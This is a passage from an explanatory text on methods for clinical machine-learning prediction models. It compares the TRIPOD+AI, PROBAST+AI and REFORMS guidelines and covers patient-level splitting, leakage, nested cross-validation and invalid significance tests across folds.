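Three guidelines now cover most of the errors in the earlier cases. TRIPOD+AI lists what a prediction study should report. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge how well developers built a model and whether they tested it fairly. REFORMS is a checklist for any field of science that uses machine learning.

### What the guidelines require

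*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) contains the detailed items of TRIPOD+AI. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions on model development and 18 on model evaluation. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items. Gilles Vandewiele, who led the re-run of the preterm birth studies, is one of its 19 authors. In the table, discrimination means how well a model separates cases from non-cases, usually measured by AUROC.

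| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several records per patient | 12a, 12c: confirm that no person's records are on both sides of a split, or describe how the study handled them | Evaluation 4.5: is there evidence that the developers avoided leakage? | 6b: explain how the split deals with dependent or duplicate records |
| Data preparation | 11: confirm separate imputation of training and test data | Evaluation 4.6: did the developers repeat every development step when resampling? | 6a: justify that every step used only training data |
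| Class balancing | 13: state why and how, and describe any recalibration | Development 4.4: did the developers recalibrate? Evaluation 4.4: did they test on data without the correction? | 4c: report all changes to the data; oversample each fold separately |
| Performance | 12e, 23a: at least discrimination and calibration, with confidence intervals | Evaluation 4.7: was the evaluation appropriate, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit? | 7a, 7b: justify the measures and report their uncertainty |
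| Comparing models | 12e: explain the method of comparison | No separate question | 7c: justify the statistical test and check its assumptions |

The guidelines have different purposes, so a study can do well on one and badly on another. Authors who describe a record-level split have met TRIPOD+AI's item on repeated records. But if their model is meant for new patients, a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should answer "no" to the question about leakage. That answer alone does not force a rating of high risk of bias, because the reviewer makes the overall judgement.

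PROBAST+AI also has separate questions for how a model was developed and how it was tested. Before recalibration, the ovarian tumour models trained on balanced data fail development question 4.4, but they pass evaluation question 4.4 because the test data kept their original class proportions. Their reported performance, including the poor calibration, is therefore trustworthy.

All three guidelines have gaps. TRIPOD+AI's item on class imbalance includes a warning that balancing makes predicted risks too high and cites the ovarian study, but it does not mention the order of balancing and splitting or the prevalence in the test data. REFORMS addresses the order by requiring developers to oversample each fold separately, which keeps copies of test records out of the training data. Taken literally, though, this would let them balance the test fold too, which would still distort calibration and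 predictive value. Only PROBAST+AI has a direct question about balanced test data, and none of the three has an item on stratified folds.

The wording on missing values also needs care, because separate imputation could mean filling gaps in the test data with the test data's own average, which a doctor with one new patient would not have. Wilimitis and Walsh advise calculating the replacement values on the training data and applying them to the test data, as would happen in a clinic.

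### How many studies comply

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 2023. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. This growth does not show that leakage became more common, because the list includes only errors that reviewers have looked for. Among the medical entries that give a total, the affected share ranges from 3 of 15 papers to 21 of 24. The 21 are the preterm birth studies. Kapoor and colleagues write that all 21 oversampled before splitting, but Vandewiele's team attributed that mistake to only 11 of them.

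Newer reviews measure compliance directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* covers 28 studies of cancer patients. Their average adherence to TRIPOD+AI was 60%, but only seven met the item on class imbalance. Some of the other 21 may not have balanced their classes and so had nothing to report. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that no study justified its sample size and no machine-learning study reported how stable its model's performance was.

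Compliance is also poor among models for other conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* rated 45 of 75 sepsis studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of their analysis, and listed potential leakage as a common problem. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that 11 of 91 studies mentioned following TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI, although 79% of the studies appeared after TRIPOD was published in 2015. Only a minority assessed calibration.

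Reviewers may score the same items differently, so these percentages are hard to compare across fields. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a common scoring system meant to solve this.

### A procedure in order

The procedure below combines the guidelines with the results of the earlier cases. It assumes a model for new patients.

```
1  STATE who will use the model, on which patients and when
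2  FIND duplicate records and patients with two identifiers; fix them
3  GROUP all records by patient
4  DIVIDE the patients into folds, stratified by outcome
5  IF the dataset is large: lock one fold away as the test set
   ELSE: use each fold as the test set in turn
   KEEP every test set at its natural prevalence
6  FOR each test set:
       training = all the other patients
       FOR each candidate setting:
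           FOR each inner fold of training, split by patient:
               fit imputation, feature selection and any balancing
                   on the other inner folds
               fit the model there; score the inner fold
       choose the setting with the best inner scores
       repeat all the fitting on the whole of training
       IF balanced: recalibrate on unbalanced training patients
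       score the test set once
7  REPORT AUROC and calibration, with intervals that resample patients
8  REFIT the final model on all the data by the same steps
9  TEST the final model at another site or in a later period
```

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | It determines the right split; a device that monitors a known wearer needs a split by time |
| 2. Duplicates | A patient-level split fails if one person has two identifiers, as happened in PTB-XL |
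| 3. Grouping | A model can otherwise score well by recognising people |
| 4. Stratification | A fold without cases has no AUROC, and uneven folds can push a pooled AUROC below 0.5 |
| 5. Natural prevalence | Predictive value and calibration depend on it |
| 6. Fitting inside the training data | Oversampling before the split took preterm models from near chance to an AUROC above 0.9 |
| 6. Inner loop | The best of many settings owes part of its score to luck |
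| 7. Calibration and intervals | Balanced ovarian models ranked women well but overstated their risk, and thousands of records may come from a few dozen people |
| 8. Refitting | Cross-validation produces several temporary models, none of them trained on all the patients |
| 9. Another site or period | ECG models usually lost accuracy at hospitals that had supplied no training data |

Splitting by patient does little harm when it is unnecessary. Wilimitis and Walsh found negligible differences between splitting by record and by patient in their intensive-care data, probably because few patients had more than one hospital stay.

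To calculate the intervals in step 7, developers draw patients at random with replacement, take all the records of each patient they draw, and recalculate the AUROC. They repeat this perhaps 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They should resample only the finished predictions, because cross-validating again inside each resampled dataset can put copies of one patient in both the training and the test folds, the same leak that oversampling before the split causes.

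### What grouped stratification cannot do

Stratifying whole patients is simple when each patient has one diagnosis, but harder when a patient has both case and non-case records, such as hospital stays with and without an infection. For such patients, the R package bioLeak uses the class of most of their records.

Suppose six patients have ten records each. Patients A, B and C each have four case records, and D, E and F have none, so 20% of all records are cases. If each patient is labelled by the majority of their records, all six count as non-cases, and stratifying by that label does not affect how they are split. The table shows one possible result, and the result of stratifying instead by whether a patient has any case record.

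| Fold | By majority class | Share of cases | By any case record | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 40% | A, D | 20% |
| 2 | C, D | 20% | B, E | 20% |
| 3 | E, F | 0% | C, F | 20% |

The majority rule can therefore leave a fold with no cases, even when the user asks for stratification. This is most likely with rare outcomes, because few patients have the outcome in most of their records. The package's documentation warns against relying on stratification when all groups have the same class. Stratifying by whether a patient has any case record works here because A, B and C have equal numbers of case records. If those numbers vary widely, it is better to count the labels, as the PTB-XL procedure does.

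No splitting rule can put a patient with the outcome in each of five folds when only four patients have it, or balance the folds when most case records come from one patient. Developers can use fewer folds, and they should check the number of case records and patients in each fold before training.

### Automated checks and their limits

bioLeak checks each fold for patients who are in both the training and the test data, and by default stops with an error if it finds any. It fits imputation, scaling and feature selection on the training data alone. In its strict mode it runs the overlap check automatically and refuses data preparation steps that the user has already fitted. It also has audit functions that look for duplicates and confounding.

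The overlap check is reliable only if the identifiers correctly distinguish patients. The documentation includes using the row number as the group among its examples of misuse. Each record then counts as a separate patient, so the check finds no overlap even if real patients have records in more than one fold. It can also miss overlap when one person has two identifiers. Nor can the check detect steps that developers took before loading the data. If they had already oversampled with SMOTE and given each artificial record a new identifier, it would find no overlap.

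The package can split data so that no patient or hospital appears in both the training and test sets, but this leaves far fewer records to use. In the documentation's example, which has 160 records from 40 people at eight sites, the training sets had only 20 to 40 records and the test sets had 36 or 44.

Readers of a published paper usually cannot see the folds. They can use *mlscorecheck* to find impossible scores, but because it works without identifiers, it cannot detect a record-level split if the scores are arithmetically consistent.

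### Tuning in an inner loop

Developers who try many settings and report the best cross-validated score overstate their model's performance. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.76 on average. The real overstatement is smaller, because estimates from the same patients tend to have errors in the same direction.

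Nested cross-validation, the two loops in step 6, prevents this. The inner loop chooses the setting without using the outer test fold, which is then used to score the model with that setting. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the result describes the whole model-building procedure, including the search for settings. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, developers must fit 505 models, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation.

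Wilimitis and Walsh compared several kinds of cross-validation on 41,121 hospital stays, 10.5% of which ended in death. They set aside a fifth of the stays, ran each method on the rest, and compared the estimates with the results on the stays they had set aside. Nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.814, and the other methods gave 0.818 to 0.821. All the estimates were slightly too low, so there was no optimistic bias for nested cross-validation to remove, and its estimate was among the least accurate.

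These data are an easy case, with thousands of deaths, a logistic regression on ten selected features and few settings to try. Wilimitis and Walsh conclude that the nested method was not worth the extra work here, but they recommend it when there are many features relative to the number of patients, or many algorithms and settings to compare. Most of the small studies in the earlier cases fit that description.

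### Held-out test set or resampling

Researchers disagree about whether a small study should set aside a test set. Collins and colleagues advise against a single split for most datasets, and Wilimitis and Walsh agree, because health data are often scarce, costly or restricted. A single split is still the most common design in published models. Kapoor and colleagues call the lack of a held-out test set a textbook error, but their example is of studies that tested models on the training data, and elsewhere they accept cross-validation.

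A calculation shows how much a small study loses. Suppose 20% of patients are cases and the true AUROC is 0.75. A standard formula gives these margins of error for one record per patient:

| Study | Cases tested | Non-cases tested | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients, a fifth held out | 8 | 32 | ±0.21 |
| 200 patients, cross-validation | 40 | 160 | ±0.09 |
| 20,000 patients, a fifth held out | 800 | 3,200 | ±0.02 |

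With 200 patients, a held-out set can hardly distinguish a useless model from an excellent one. The margin for cross-validation is slightly too small because the formula treats all the predictions as coming from one model, but this error is far smaller than the difference between the first two rows. With 20,000 patients, the held-out set is precise enough, and the developers need to run the procedure only once.

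The best argument for locking away a test set is that developers make choices they cannot repeat in code. They look at plots, drop a feature that seems unreliable, or change the definition of the outcome. Moons and colleagues ask whether developers repeated all their steps during resampling, and developers who made such choices cannot truthfully answer "yes". If the hop-trial researchers had locked away a test set before selecting their features, the selection would not have biased the test results, but a fifth of their 72 participants would have given them a test set of only 14 people.

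For a small study, it is better to fix the analysis choices in advance, write them into the program, and cross-validate the whole procedure on all the patients. Choices that the developers could not fix in advance can still make the performance estimate optimistic, and they can check for this only on new patients. Holding out a fifth of 200 patients would remove that optimism but leave an estimate too imprecise to be useful.

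### Comparing models across folds

Developers often use cross-validation to decide which of two models is better. They calculate the difference in AUROC in each of ten folds and apply a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. The test assumes the ten differences are independent, but they are correlated because any two training sets share eight ninths of their records and each test fold is part of the training data in the other nine rounds.

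In May 2026, Zeng, Li and colleagues reported how often researchers wrongly treat results from cross-validation folds as independent (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*). They searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 and found 1,875 that compared models. More than half gave no clear statistical test or confidence interval. Only 210 used a test on results from the folds and described it well enough to assess, and 204 of those (97%) assumed the results were independent. Zeng and colleagues write that they had made the same mistake in their own earlier papers.

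The proportion of correct studies did not vary detectably with the journal's impact factor or policies, or with whether the researchers shared their data and code. However, only six of the 210 studies were correct, so the analysis could have detected only very large differences.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let *σ*² be the true variance of the difference in one fold, *ρ* the correlation between folds and *K* the number of folds. Then

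true variance of the average = *σ*² × (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)/*K*

variance the t-test assumes, on average = *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*)/*K*.

When results from different folds are correlated, the t-test underestimates the variance of their average for two reasons. The correlation increases the true variance, and it also makes the results more similar to one another, which lowers the estimate. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 1.9/0.9, or about 2.1, times the t-test's estimate. The test would then find a significant difference between two equally good models about 15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

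Zeng and colleagues measured how often a paired t-test finds a false difference between two models, using 420 simulated scenarios built from data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forests and metabolism. They made two copies of each sample, shuffled the same share of labels independently in each, and trained the same algorithm on both, so neither model had an expected advantage. The test found a significant difference about 19% of the time. When they repeated the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times and included all 300 differences in the test, the rate rose to 77%. Repetition adds no new data, so a chance difference in the sample remains while the assumed standard error shrinks towards zero. With enough repetitions, the false-positive rate approaches 100%.

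DeLong's test, a common way to compare two AUROCs, also gave too many false positives when the predictions came from cross-validation, with rates of 21% and 77% in the one dataset tested. Paired tests of this kind are valid with a single held-out test set and one record per patient.

A t-test on ten folds cannot be repaired from its own results, because the ten differences do not reveal the variance and the correlation separately. Each alternative handles this in its own way:

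| Test | Treatment of the correlation | Scenarios with too many false positives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, ten folds | Ignores it | about 64% | Overstates the evidence |
| Corrected resampled t-test | Assumes it equals the share of records in each test fold | 19% with five folds, 44% with ten | Fails if the correlation is higher |
| 5×2 t-test | Uses five rounds of two-fold cross-validation | few | Misses many real differences |
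| SHARP | Estimates it from separate halves of the data | few | Trains on half the data |

Zeng and colleagues propose SHARP (split-half repeated), which randomly divides the dataset into two halves and, within each half, cross-validates both models and averages the differences in their performance. The halves share no records, so the two averages are independent, and the gap between them gives an estimate of the variance. Repeating the division many times gives an estimate of the correlation between repetitions. When patients have several records, developers would have to divide the data by patient rather than by record to keep the halves independent.

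In the simulations, SHARP detected real differences more often than the 5×2 test, by 28 percentage points on average. However, with five folds in each half, every model trains on only 40% of the data. A flexible model that needs many patients may perform worse than a simple one at that size, even if it is the better choice on the full dataset. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small samples. The corrected t-test produced too many false positives in their main simulations but not in a second set with a different design. The team that devised SHARP made these comparisons, and other groups have not yet confirmed them on clinical data with repeated records.

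A finding may still be true if its significance test was invalid, because the test does not affect the AUROCs and a large difference between them may remain significant under a valid test. Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, and how many values they entered into it, so that readers can judge the finding. The number of values matters because five-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times could supply either 100 averages or 500 separate differences, which give different p-values.
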